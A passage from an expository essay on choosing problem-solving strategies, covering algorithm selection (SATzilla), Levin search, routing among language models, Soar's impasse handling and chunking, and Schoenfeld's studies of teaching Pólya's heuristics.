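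One of Lindauer and colleagues' test collections had only two solvers, and the perfect selector's score was ten times better than the single best solver's. By the bound above, running both solvers without a time limit would have come within a factor of two of the perfect selector, so most of that tenfold advantage comes from not being stuck with the wrong solver.

Time limits make selection more valuable. If ten solvers share an hour equally, each has six minutes, and a problem that takes the best of them seven minutes goes unsolved. For one set of industrial SAT formulas, even the best solver often ran out of time, so dividing the time was often a bad idea. Dividing the time works well on many other problems. Xu, Hutter and colleagues note in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* that a simple parallel portfolio called ppfolio and a more elaborate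 system called 3S together won seven gold medals and 16 other medals at the 2011 SAT competition.

### What a short hint is worth

The same argument applies to advice. Suppose a worker given the right *b*-bit hint could solve a problem and check the answer in one second. Without the hint, we can run a copy of the worker on every *b*-bit string, giving each copy an equal share of the time, until one produces an answer that passes the check. There are 2ᵇ strings, so this takes at most 2ᵇ seconds.

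| Length of hint | Strings to try | Longest time without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 64 | About a minute |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

Picking one question from a list of fifty stock questions, such as "What stays the same?", gives less than six bits of information, so it can shorten a search by at most a factor of about fifty. If a 40-bit hint were missing, a million processors each trying one possible hint per second could go through them all in about 13 days. But a ten-word sentence from a vocabulary of about a thousand words can carry 100 bits, and nobody can try all such sentences.

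This limits the claim that good advice must already contain the solution. If the fastest way to solve a problem without help takes 10³⁰ steps, even the best 40-bit hint leaves at least about 10¹⁸. So if a strategy question has a short answer, either trying every possible answer takes little computation or, on a sufficiently hard problem, knowing the right one doesn't make the rest easy. Both conclusions depend on being able to check the result.

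In the 1970s, Leonid Levin extended the idea to a search that needs no portfolio. It runs every possible program, giving each program of *l* bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the total time. The shares never add up to more than one if the programming language is chosen so that no complete program is the beginning of another. A program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps, plus *c* more to check its answer, will have been run and checked by the time the whole search has taken 2ˡ(*t* + *c*) steps. *Searching for Bobby Fisher*, a blog post, derives the same bound. Whoever runs the search doesn't have to know which program will succeed, or why.

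The factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so in theory Levin's search is as fast as any program that solves it, up to a constant factor. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* (Hutter, 2002) reduces the factor to five by considering only programs that come with proofs of correctness, but it adds other terms, including the time needed to find those proofs. These constants are too large to be practical. In Levin's search, a program of only 100 bits, or about 13 typed characters, already gives a factor of about 10³⁰.

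However, what counts as short depends on the language, and experience can change the language. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a Levin-style search that solves problems in sequence and can reuse earlier solutions. If it has stored a thousand solutions, it can refer to any of them in ten bits, even one that originally took 500 bits to write. Perhaps something similar happens when people practise. "Look for an invariant" is a short hint to a mathematician, but a beginner would need several pages of explanation to use it, and nobody could find those pages by trying random strings.

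### How SATzilla picks a solver

SATzilla applies Rice's framework to SAT. For the version entered in the 2007 SAT competition, Xu and colleagues ran seven solvers on thousands of formulas from earlier competitions and measured 48 features of each formula. They then fitted a model for each solver that predicts the logarithm of its running time from the features. Some features are counts, such as the number of variables, and others describe how the variables are connected. Some also come from running a search procedure on the formula for about a second, so SATzilla bases its choice of solver partly on brief attempts at the problem.

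When the version for mixed formulas receives a new one, it goes through these steps:

1. It runs one solver for five seconds and another for two, in case the formula is easy.
2. If neither succeeds, it computes the features.
3. It predicts how long each solver in its portfolio would take.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time, and if that one crashes, the next best.

In Xu and colleagues' data, the five-second run alone solved 43% of the mixed formulas. Computing the features took about three seconds on average for random formulas and 14 for industrial ones. For 19% of the industrial formulas it took more than a minute, so SATzilla stopped computing them and ran a backup solver. On the mixed test formulas, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds, including the time spent choosing a solver, while the single best solver averaged 389.

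So choosing a method can take much less time than carrying it out, even for a problem as hard as SAT. The choice doesn't have to be right every time. Picking the second-best solver does little harm if it takes ten seconds longer than the best, but a lot if it never finishes. Xu and colleagues therefore designed their models to help SATzilla avoid the mistakes that waste the most time.

### How much of the gap selectors close

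By 2011, SATzilla used 115 features and chose a solver by comparing them in pairs and counting votes. Xu and colleagues compared it with the winner in each category of that year's competition and with a perfect selector choosing from all the entrants. Measured by formulas solved, SATzilla closed 90.1% of the gap between the winner and the perfect selector on random formulas, 53.2% on hand-designed ones and 27.7% on those from applications, which people most needed to solve.

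Lindauer and colleagues tested selectors on a wider range of problems. In 2017, perfect selection was on average 31.8 times better than the single best solver on the tests that measured running time. Across all the tests, the best selector left 38% of the gap between the two open, about the same as the 37% left by the 2015 winner under a somewhat different scoring system. Two of the eight entries in 2017 left more than 200% open on average, which is far worse than always using the single best solver. The 2017 winner also got lucky on one test, where it would have matched its score less than 1% of the time with other random settings. With a typical score on that test, it would have come third.

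The regress objection also applies to the competition on a small scale. Different selectors did best on different tests, so anyone with a new kind of problem first has to choose a selector. The best single selector had reduced the gap from 100% to 38%. Lindauer and colleagues calculated that always choosing the best of the submitted selectors would have reduced it by only nine more points, to 29%. Here, at least, choosing among selectors adds much less than choosing among solvers did, so people can stop at one selector without losing much.

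Recent selectors do somewhat better on some problems. In the travelling salesman problem, a program has to find a short route through a set of cities. On 267 such problems, *ST-GNN-AAAS* (2026) closed 72% of the gap in solution quality, ranging from 63% to 84% across families of problems. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) describes another selector, which closed 73% with a ten-second limit and 66% with a 60-second limit. Both selectors use neural networks that process the problem as a graph. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because they measure the quality of routes on a single type of problem.

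Selection helps most when different methods fail on different problems. One example is finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) describes a selector for this problem that was 8.27 times faster than the single best solver. On networks with a strong community structure, it reduced the share of unfinished runs from 29% to 5%. In warehouse planning, by contrast, *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (2026) found that one method was often the best or nearly the best. The main exception was a collection where local search did best on small and medium-sized problems but ran out of time on large ones. When the usual approach nearly always works, even a perfect answer to "which approach looks promising?" can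 improve results only slightly.

### Choosing among language models

With language models, selection is called routing. A router predicts which model will answer a question best and sends the question to that model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models and 21 datasets. Different models were best at different subjects, which is necessary for routing to help, but the leading routers scored about the same, and several recent ones didn't reliably beat the single best model.

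*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores for the benchmark's group of 20 small models:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| The single best model every time | 68.01 |
| The best router | 71.94 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A model that got the question right, if there was one | 91.64 |

The best router closed about 17% of the gap between the single best model and perfect selection. It did slightly worse than a rule that used only the question's dataset and picked the best model for that dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that routers mostly learn to tell broad subjects apart, such as mathematics from programming. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, one of the leading routers picked a successful one only 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random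 picks.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 21 routing methods. More training data and larger networks for processing the question improved routing only modestly. The paper attributes this to routers having to predict which model will succeed before any model has tried the question, when some difficulties appear only during an attempt. It suggests giving routers part of an answer or a model's confidence after a first try. SATzilla's short trial runs provide this kind of information.

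Part of the remaining gap may come from overestimating how well perfect selection could do. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that the usual estimates are too high because of the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the highest of several noisy measurements to be high partly by luck. As an extreme example, suppose 20 models each have an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly. At least one of them will be right on all but about one question in a million, so perfect selection, estimated in hindsight, would seem to score almost 100%. But no router could average more than 50%, because it has to choose before the models answer, when all of them are equally likely to be right.

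If someone can check the answers, though, they can run all 20 models and keep a correct one. This scores almost 100% but takes about 20 times as much compute as running one model. Trying every model can therefore succeed even when there is no good way to choose one in advance. When answers can't be checked reliably, as with research proposals, running all the models produces 20 proposals and no reliable way to pick the best.

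### Approaches that nobody has listed

Before algorithm selection starts, someone has written the solvers, decided which features of a problem to measure, and run every solver on many similar problems. Xu and colleagues note that finding good features generally takes an expert. Pellegrino and Mauro automate part of this work by turning a problem into a graph and counting small patterns in it. On problems from the 2023–2025 MiniZinc Challenges, a competition for constraint solvers, their features beat an established set of hand-designed ones with one type of learning program and did about as well with two others. But they still had records of how the solvers had performed. Nobody has comparable records for a new research problem, where each approach may have been tried once or not at all.

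More importantly, a selector can't choose an approach that isn't in its portfolio. In one category of the 2007 SAT competition, the solver TTS solved only 39 formulas, while Minisat solved 72. But 12 of those 39 were formulas that no other solver could solve. Without TTS in the portfolio, even a perfect selector would have failed on all 12. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2011, when the solvers that contributed most to SATzilla were often ones with unusual strategies rather than the best overall.

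Levin's search avoids this limitation because it includes every program, but its running time includes the factor 2ˡ. Another option is to start with a working program and improve it gradually. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, an AI system that rewrites SAT solvers and uses test results to guide further changes. It started with code from the 2024 competition and produced a solver that beat the winners from both 2024 and 2025 on the 2024 formulas. This comparison favours SATLUTION because it had used the same formulas for feedback, but nobody had given it the winning design as an option.

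Testing along the way can greatly shorten such a search. Suppose an improvement consists of ten changes, each taking 20 bits to describe. If a test can show whether each change helps before the next one is made, trying every possibility takes at most 10 × 2²⁰ attempts, or about ten million. If the changes help only when all ten are in place, there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, and earlier results don't help in choosing which to try next.

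## How Soar and earlier rule-based programs decided what to do when stuck

SATzilla usually chooses a solver once per formula, but many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s had to choose what to do after almost every step. They stored knowledge as if–then rules, and several rules often applied at once. Their designers had to deal with the regress objection in working code, because a program that reasons about which rule to use also needs some way to direct that reasoning.

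### Rules about other rules

MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, worked backwards from the conclusion it was trying to establish. It collected every rule that could lead to that conclusion and tried them all. In *Meta-Rules*, Davis (1980) warned that this would become impractical when a program had a hundred or more rules for the same goal, a problem he called saturation. He doubted that narrower conditions on each rule would solve it, because anyone adding a rule would have to compare it with all the others.

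His answer was meta-rules, which are rules about when other rules are likely to be useful. He built them into TEIRESIAS, a program that helped people construct systems like MYCIN, but he explained them with examples about the stock market. One ordinary rule recommends Pacific Gas and Electric, with a certainty of 0.7, if the investment is long-term, the risk should be low and a recession is coming. If the leading economic indicators have been rising for months, one meta-rule marks rules that mention a recession as probably not useful. Another puts rules that mention low risk ahead of those that mention high risk if the client is over 60.

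This advice mostly changes the order in which the program tries rules. If Davis had made "the indicators are not rising" a condition of the recession rule, the program could never have used that rule while they were rising. He compares the reordering to how a doctor treats the case of a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain and vomiting. The cause might be acute intermittent porphyria, but that is rare in children and takes a lot of work to diagnose, so the doctor considers appendicitis first. TEIRESIAS removes a rule from the list only when the rule is certain to be useless.

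A meta-rule identifies other rules by their content. For example, TEIRESIAS checks whether the code of each ordinary rule mentions a recession, so the same advice also covers rules added later. A list of rule names would need updating whenever someone added a relevant rule.

Meta-rules may need ordering too. Before applying them, TEIRESIAS looks for second-order meta-rules about how to use them, then for third-order ones, and so on. When it reaches a level with no rules, it works back down, using the same reasoning program at each level. A fixed procedure combines the advice, deletes the useless rules, and sorts the rest by required order and likely usefulness.

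Suppose the client is 65 and the indicators are rising. The Pacific Gas and Electric rule mentions both low risk and a recession, so one meta-rule moves it ahead of the high-risk rules while the other moves it towards the end. Davis's procedure lists required orderings before usefulness, so the rule would presumably go ahead of the high-risk ones, and the program does not reason further about whether this is wise.

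Davis wrote roughly a dozen meta-rules but no second-order ones, so TEIRESIAS never had to go up more than one level. But he hadn't looked very hard for second-order rules. MYCIN was also still small enough to try every relevant rule, and he admitted that meta-rules were something of "a solution looking for a problem".

BB1, developed by Barbara Hayes-Roth, is a blackboard system, in which separate pieces of program read and add to a shared record of partial solutions. It has a second blackboard for decisions about how to proceed, such as which part of the problem to work on first. Some pieces of program can revise this strategy during a run, and they compete for computing time with the pieces that work on the problem. A simple scheduler runs the waiting action that best fits the current strategy, without reasoning about the choice. *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard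 Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) uses PROTEAN, a program for working out protein structures, to show that BB1 could combine hierarchical planning, taking opportunities as they arise, and reasoning from goals.

### How Soar detects an impasse

Soar, which dates from 1982, reasons about what to do next only when its rules don't settle the question. It has no separate levels of meta-rules. In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) presented it as a design for general intelligence, and researchers still use it. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes version 9.6 as a fixed set of building blocks for AI agents.

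Soar treats every task as a search from a starting state to a desired one. Operators, such as moves in a puzzle, turn one state into another. Soar chooses and uses them in a repeating cycle:

1. Propose: rules that match the current state suggest operators.
2. Compare: rules add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another, that an operator is unacceptable, or that two are equally good.
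3. Select: a fixed procedure works out which operator the preferences favour.
4. Apply: rules carry out the operator and produce a new state.

All the matching rules act in parallel, and Soar selects nothing until they have no more to add. The selection procedure contains no knowledge about any particular task. If the preferences don't determine a choice, Soar has reached an impasse, of which the 1987 version has four types:

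- In a tie, several operators remain and nothing favours one of them.
- In a conflict, the preferences contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and B above A.
- In a no-change impasse, the cycle produces nothing new, perhaps because Soar has selected an operator that no rule can carry out.
- In a rejection, rules have ruled out the current choice and there is no alternative.

The same scheme, with slightly different names for the types, appears in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares Soar with newer agents.

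Soar responds to any impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it, and works on the subgoal with the same cycle and rules. Newell and colleagues called this universal subgoaling, because any decision can become a problem to solve. A Soar subgoal can draw on all of the program's rules and everything in its working memory, whereas a copy in meta-execution sees only part of the situation.

### A tie in the eight-puzzle

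The eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board. The aim is to reach a target arrangement by sliding tiles into the gap. Newell and colleagues use this example, with a dot for the gap:

| Start | Target |
|---|---|
| 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 6 4 | 8 · 4 |
| 7 · 5 | 7 6 5 |

Three moves are possible. The 6 can go down, the 5 can go left, or the 7 can go right. If no rule prefers any of them, they tie, and Soar creates a subgoal to choose among them.

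In the subgoal, Soar proposes three new operators, each of which evaluates one move. If no rule can evaluate a move directly, Soar reaches another impasse and creates a second subgoal. There, it sets up the board in its working memory and makes the move. A rule scores the result as 1 if the tile has moved into its target place, −1 if it has left its target place, and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 scores 1, while moving the 5 or the 7 scores −1 because both started in the right place.

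Other rules turn these scores into preferences. The 6 is now the best choice, which resolves the tie, so the subgoals disappear and Soar makes the move on the original board. Soar has answered the strategy question "which move should I try?" with a small object-level search, trying each move and looking at the result. Christiano expects strategy questions to be answered this way, and here it took only two levels of subgoals.

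The quality of the answer depends on the scoring rule. For the next move, sliding the 8 down and sliding the 1 right both score 0, and the other moves score −1, so Soar treats the first two as equally good and picks one at random. But the puzzle can be solved in three more moves after sliding the 8 down, and needs at least five after sliding the 1 right. Soar can't detect this difference by looking one move ahead with this rule.

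### What stops the subgoals

Soar also has to choose which of the three evaluations to do first. Without a rule for that choice, it would reach another tie, then a tie over how to resolve that one, and so on. Newell and colleagues avoided this by adding a default rule that marks the evaluations as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. If the evaluations don't settle the original choice, another default rule marks the moves as equally good.

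Soar had 52 default rules of this general kind. Some return it to an earlier state after a failure, or keep it from repeating an operator it has already tried in the same state. Without the defaults or other knowledge about the task, Soar can fall into an endless series of nested impasses. *NL2GenSym* (2025), a paper on generating rules for Soar, presents this potentially endless nesting as a strength because it allows richer reasoning. In practice, a program also needs rules for recognising when a choice isn't worth thinking about.

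The rest of the protection comes from the architecture. Soar never deliberates about how to interpret preferences or whether it has reached an impasse. It also monitors every level continuously, so if it finds a reason to reject one of two moves while comparing them, it immediately selects the other and abandons the comparison. Isolated workers could stop early like this only if someone told them their answers were no longer needed.

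These mechanisms prevent endless regress, but they can't supply a missing approach. When a rejection reaches the top level, Soar stops. Soar could choose which operator to try, but Newell and colleagues had to give it the operators for each task. They listed creating new task representations among the abilities it still lacked.

Often, though, Soar doesn't need to choose a search method from a portfolio, because the method follows from what its rules contain about the task. With a rule for scoring states, the cycle produces hill climbing, in which the program keeps making the move that looks best. If Soar can recognise only the final goal, the cycle produces depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can before trying another. If a rule adds that every second move belongs to an opponent, the result is the standard search for two-player games.

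### Remembering how an impasse ended

When a subgoal produces a result, Soar can save it as a new rule. If a similar situation comes up again, that rule supplies the result immediately and no impasse occurs. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) proposed this process, called chunking, as a general learning mechanism.

To find the conditions for a new rule, Soar works backwards from the result through the rules that contributed to it until it reaches facts that existed before the subgoal. It leaves out everything else, including lines of search that led nowhere. In the eight-puzzle example, the contributing rules checked whether the tile would move into its target place but never used the number 6. The new rule therefore gives a score of 1 to any tile that can move into its target place.

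How widely a learned rule applies depends on how the programmers described the problem. Soar's designers tested this on 35 stored sequences of eight-puzzle moves. Without sharing between sequences, these would have required 170 rules. Sharing reduced the number to 112, and describing the tiles' positions relative to each other reduced it further to 61. With the original description, Soar couldn't find the tiles next to the gap without reading their numbers and absolute positions, so the rules it learned included these irrelevant details.

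In one eight-puzzle, Soar examined 20 states without learning, 15 while learning, and 10 when it solved the same puzzle again. When it practised on a different puzzle first, it examined 16, so some of what it learned carried over.

A larger test used R1-Soar, which reproduced part of R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. The researchers ran the same small order with different amounts of hand-written advice about what to do next, and counted decision cycles:

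| Hand-written advice | Without learning | While learning | Same order again | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 rules | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 rules | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

Two good hand-written rules of advice cut the work by 86%, which is strong evidence that a little strategic knowledge can replace a lot of search. Soar could also learn such rules itself, but it needed more of them because each was more specific.

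The drop to seven cycles is less impressive because the order was the same. In a later test, an extended R1-Soar processed 15 orders in a total of 1,583 cycles before learning, 1,361 during the first round of learning, and 812 when it repeated the orders afterwards. After a second round, it needed 261. The first round's gain came mainly from reusing results within the same order. What Soar learned from one order had little effect on the others, and sometimes slowed them down because an overly general rule led the search the wrong way.

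Chunking also preserves mistakes in the knowledge it starts from. If the eight-puzzle scoring rule overvalues a move, the learned rules will reach the same wrong judgment more quickly. Distillation by itself has the same weakness.

### When learning makes the program slower

A learned rule saves time only if checking whether it applies takes less time than the reasoning it replaces. *A Transformational Analysis of Expensive Chunks* (Kim and Rosenbloom, 1995) describes the utility problem, in which a program runs more slowly after learning. In Soar, this can be caused by a few expensive chunks, which are learned rules whose conditions are very slow to check.

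Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect on eight tasks. In the last column of this table, a number below 1 means that Soar spent more time matching rules after learning:

| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Speed-up in total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53 times | 0.99 |
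| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.21 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.59 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 times | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.20 times | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.13 times | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09 times | 5.04 |

Soar took far fewer actions on every task. But on the magic square, each action took about 25 times as long, so the total matching time quadrupled after Soar had learned only five rules.

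The delay comes from the many ways a rule's conditions might fit the facts in memory. Suppose a learned rule applies when a chain of ten links connects two points on a map, and three links lead out of every point. The program then has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, chains to check from a single starting point. Before learning, Soar could use its preferences to decide which link to follow first. It can't do this while matching a rule, because matching is a fixed process that runs to the end whatever the program has learned. So chunking may only move the search from the reasoning into memory, where strategic knowledge can't guide it.

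Tambe and colleagues found this problem in only the first four tasks in the table, out of several dozen programmed in Soar. They solved it by restricting the language in which programmers write rules, so that matching a learned rule can take only a limited amount of work. This restriction makes some tasks more awkward to describe. Several other methods of the time reduced the average computation that learned rules required, but according to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, none guaranteed that using a rule would take no more computation than solving the problem without it.

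### Asking a language model at an impasse

Recent systems use language models to supply knowledge that programmers once had to write by hand. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot agent in which a language model translates between plain language and Soar's symbols and provides common-sense knowledge. Soar still does the planning and records past experiences. In NL2GenSym, a language model turns plain-language descriptions into Soar rules.

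*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation agent that uses a language model to resolve impasses. When the agent doesn't know enough to make a decision, it sends the model a description of the impasse and asks for advice. Chunking then stores the solution as a permanent rule, so the agent doesn't have to ask about the same problem again. This could help most when Soar has run out of options, since a language model may suggest something that no programmer listed.

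But it is harder to know when such a rule should apply. Soar could leave the number 6 out of its eight-puzzle rule because it had a record of which facts the reasoning used. A language model's answer has no such record, so a rule based on it may depend on irrelevant details or leave out something important. Bad advice could also persist, because standard chunking adds rules but never deletes or changes them. Where Soar can simulate the result of a suggestion, as it does with moves in the eight-puzzle, it could test the model's advice in a subgoal before storing it.

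## Whether people solve more mathematics when they ask what to try next

Teachers have spent decades trying to get students to ask strategy questions, so there is some direct evidence about whether asking them helps. *Learning to think mathematically*, by Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who studies how people learn the subject, reviews what happened when teachers gave students the mathematician George Pólya's advice on how to approach an unfamiliar problem. The review also quotes Allen Newell, one of the designers of Soar, who summed up his field's attitude as "Polya revered and Polya ignored". AI researchers admired Pólya's advice but found it too informal to build on.

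### Pólya's questions

Pólya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, divides problem solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the solution. For each stage he lists questions that teachers can ask students, or students can ask themselves, such as "What is the unknown?", "Do you know a related problem?" and "Could you restate the problem?" He considers thinking of a plan the main achievement, and many of the questions are meant to help students do that.

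In his first example, students have to find the diagonal of a room from its length, width and height. A related problem is to find the diagonal of a rectangle, which they can do with Pythagoras' theorem. If the floor is 3 metres by 4, its diagonal is 5 metres. If the room is 12 metres high, this height and the floor's diagonal are the short sides of another right-angled triangle, so the diagonal of the room is 13 metres.

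Pólya knew that this question often has too many answers, because almost every problem is related to many others. He suggests looking for a familiar problem with the same unknown or a similar one. He also warns that it is hard to have a good idea with little knowledge of a subject, and impossible with none. He thinks people learn to solve problems as they learn to swim, by imitation and practice, so he advises teachers to keep asking the questions until students begin to ask them at the right moment without help. This is close to the view that people learn what to try through practice, although for Pólya the questions are part of what students practise.

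Mathematicians recognised their own work in Pólya's book, but for a long time there was little evidence that it helped students. According to Schoenfeld, critics usually complained that Pólya's strategies describe good work without telling anyone how to produce it. A reader can see that a finished solution used an analogy, yet have no idea how to find one. In the foreword to a later edition, the mathematician Ian Stewart mentions that coaches for the International Mathematical Olympiads unanimously agreed that their students didn't learn this way. The students started with a lot of talent and developed it by working on many hard problems. Stewart suspects that they already knew the strategies and mainly needed more mathematics to use them on.

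### A dozen techniques under one name

Schoenfeld thought the strategies were sound but that each was really a family of narrower techniques. He shows this with the advice to look at special cases, which means something different in each of these problems:

- Find a formula for 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n + 1)!. Here it helps to try n = 1, 2 and 3, which give 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24. The pattern suggests 1 − 1/(n + 1)!.
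- Find how the roots of a polynomial change when its coefficients are written in reverse order. Trying degrees 1, 2 and 3 in turn can waste a lot of time. It is better to choose a polynomial that is easy to factor, such as (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2), whose roots are −1/2, −4 and 2/3. The reversed polynomial has roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2, so each root has turned into its reciprocal.
- Decide whether a sequence settles down if each term is the average of the previous two. The useful special case is to start with 0 and 1. The next terms are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8, and the sequence approaches 2/3, which suggests that it always settles two thirds of the way from the first term to the second.

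Schoenfeld says he could find a dozen more techniques for special cases, and that almost all of Pólya's strategies cover many narrower techniques in the same way. The evidence he reviews suggests that students can learn these techniques. But if twelve strategies each cover twelve techniques, there are 144 to choose from, and a student with 20 minutes could spend about eight seconds on each. This is a classroom example of the regress objection, because a student who asks what to try and is told to "look at special cases" still has to work out which ones.

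Using a related problem involves even more decisions. According to Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, students must think of using the strategy, come up with some related problems, pick the right one, solve it, and then see whether its method or its result helps. One of his examples is to prove that a, b, c and d are equal if a² + b² + c² + d² = ab + bc + cd + da. Many students sensibly tried two numbers first, but chose a² + b² = ab. The useful version is a² + b² = ab + ba, because the products in the original equation form a cycle that returns to a. It rearranges to (a − b)² = 0. Doubling the original equation and rearranging it similarly gives (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − d)² + (d − a)² = 0, so the four numbers are equal.

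Students can learn to choose, though, when the set of techniques is small enough. Calculus students learn fewer than a dozen important techniques for finding integrals, and most can use each one when told which to use, but choosing is harder. For example, the quickest way to integrate x/(x² − 4) is to substitute u = x² − 4, but a student who notices that the denominator factors may start a much longer calculation. Schoenfeld gave half of a calculus class a procedure for selecting a technique, based on how experts do it. The other half studied as usual with the textbook's mixed exercises. The first group did significantly better on the test, although they studied for an average of 7.1 hours compared with 8.8 for the second group and received no extra teaching in the techniques themselves.

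This result gives some support to the view that strategy questions have useful answers, but it concerns a short, known list of methods. Choosing from such a list is more like SATzilla's choice among seven solvers than like searching for a proof. Schoenfeld expected choosing a method to become much harder, and more important, in mathematics generally.

### Twenty minutes on one approach

Schoenfeld recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems, to see how they chose what to try. He drew a timeline of each session, showing whether they were reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing or verifying at each minute. Small triangles on a mathematician's timeline mark the points where he commented on how the work was going.

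In a typical session, two students read the problem, quickly chose an approach, and spent the rest of their 20 minutes on it, although it clearly wasn't working. When Schoenfeld asked how the result of that approach would have helped them, they couldn't say. Roughly 60% of the attempts in his collection of more than a hundred videotapes followed this pattern, in which students were certain to fail if their first choice was wrong.

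The mathematician spent more than half his time trying to understand a difficult two-part problem. He had fewer of the necessary facts at hand than most of the students, and he thought of many unpromising approaches, but he kept checking his progress and dropped the ones that led nowhere. He solved the problem, which most of the students who tried it failed to do.

A doctorate doesn't guarantee that a mathematician can think of things to try when no method is obvious. Selden and Selden distinguish this ability from knowing a field so well that solving its problems is nearly automatic. They describe a pilot study of eight mathematicians with doctorates, many of whom neither solved the problems nor monitored their work as expected.

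School gives students little chance to practise changing course. Schoenfeld observed a dozen geometry classes for a year and never saw students work on anything he would call a problem. They did exercises, sometimes 45 in one homework assignment, and the teacher had already indicated which method to use. He also asked students in twelve mathematics classes how long a typical homework problem should take, and how long it was reasonable to work on a problem before concluding that it was impossible. Their answers averaged 2.2 minutes and 11.7 minutes. So students may stay with one approach too long and still give up on the problem too early.

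### Three questions about work in progress

In Schoenfeld's college course on problem solving, students spent about a third of class time working in groups of three or four. He walked around the room and could ask any group three questions at any time:

1. What exactly are you doing?
2. Why are you doing it?
3. How does it help you?

At first the students usually had no answer to Schoenfeld's questions. Once they realised that he would keep asking, they started to discuss their answers beforehand, and by the end of the term this was a habit. After the course, students solved more problems, and fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern of choosing an approach and sticking to it whatever happened. Schoenfeld warns that the change takes most of a semester.

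These questions are easier to answer than "what should be tried next?", because they are about work the students are already doing. Students don't need to know the solution to notice that they can't say how a calculation will help. Noticing this takes a minute and doesn't require another search, but it does require knowing what the calculation is for. A copy in meta-execution that has received only a small part of the problem might not know that.

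The fall from 60% to under 20% between attempts before and after the course is large, but the students also spent the term learning techniques and solving problems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the three questions.

### Choosing better or stopping sooner

One pair's session after the course shows how students can improve without choosing well. Their first approach relied on an unjustified assumption, which they noticed after a few minutes. Their second led to complicated calculations that took eight and a half minutes. Then one of them said they weren't getting anywhere and should start again. They did, and soon found a solution. Their first two choices were bad, but they abandoned them with enough time left to try a third.

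A calculation with invented numbers shows how much moving on from a failing approach can help. Suppose students have 20 minutes, and each approach they think of has an independent 30% chance of being right. Five minutes is enough to solve the problem with a right approach or to see that a wrong one is failing. Students who never abandon their first approach succeed 30% of the time. Those who move on after five minutes can try four approaches, which raises their success rate to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Even if they mistakenly abandoned half of the right approaches, they would still succeed 48% of the time.

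There is some evidence that students choose better too. Schoenfeld reports that students in his course improved more at coming up with plausible approaches than a control group did. He and Herrmann also asked students to sort problems into related groups before and after a month-long intensive course. Before the course, students grouped problems by the words and objects in them. Someone who does this will put a proof that two lines meet in only one point with a problem about counting lines. A mathematician is more likely to put it with a proof that a function has only one inverse, because both proofs begin by supposing that there are two. After the course, the students grouped problems more as experts did, by the principles and methods needed to solve them.

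Students who see that two problems need the same method have a better chance of answering "do you know a related problem?" usefully, although sorting problems isn't the same as solving them. The course seems to have made students better both at choosing an approach and at stopping when it was a bad one. The recorded sessions are better evidence for the improvement in stopping, because they show students abandoning bad choices.

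### Seven students and five strategies

Schoenfeld had tested the strategies more directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (1979). Seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley worked on the same 20 practice problems for the same total time and saw the same solutions. Four, chosen at random, also learned five strategies and saw notes beside each solution showing where it used a strategy. The strategies were to draw a diagram, look for a pattern when the problem involves a whole number n, argue by contradiction, try fewer variables, and set subgoals.

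Each student had 20 minutes for each of five problems before the training and five others afterwards. These are the numbers they solved completely:

| Student | Learned the strategies | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Yes | 0 | 2 |

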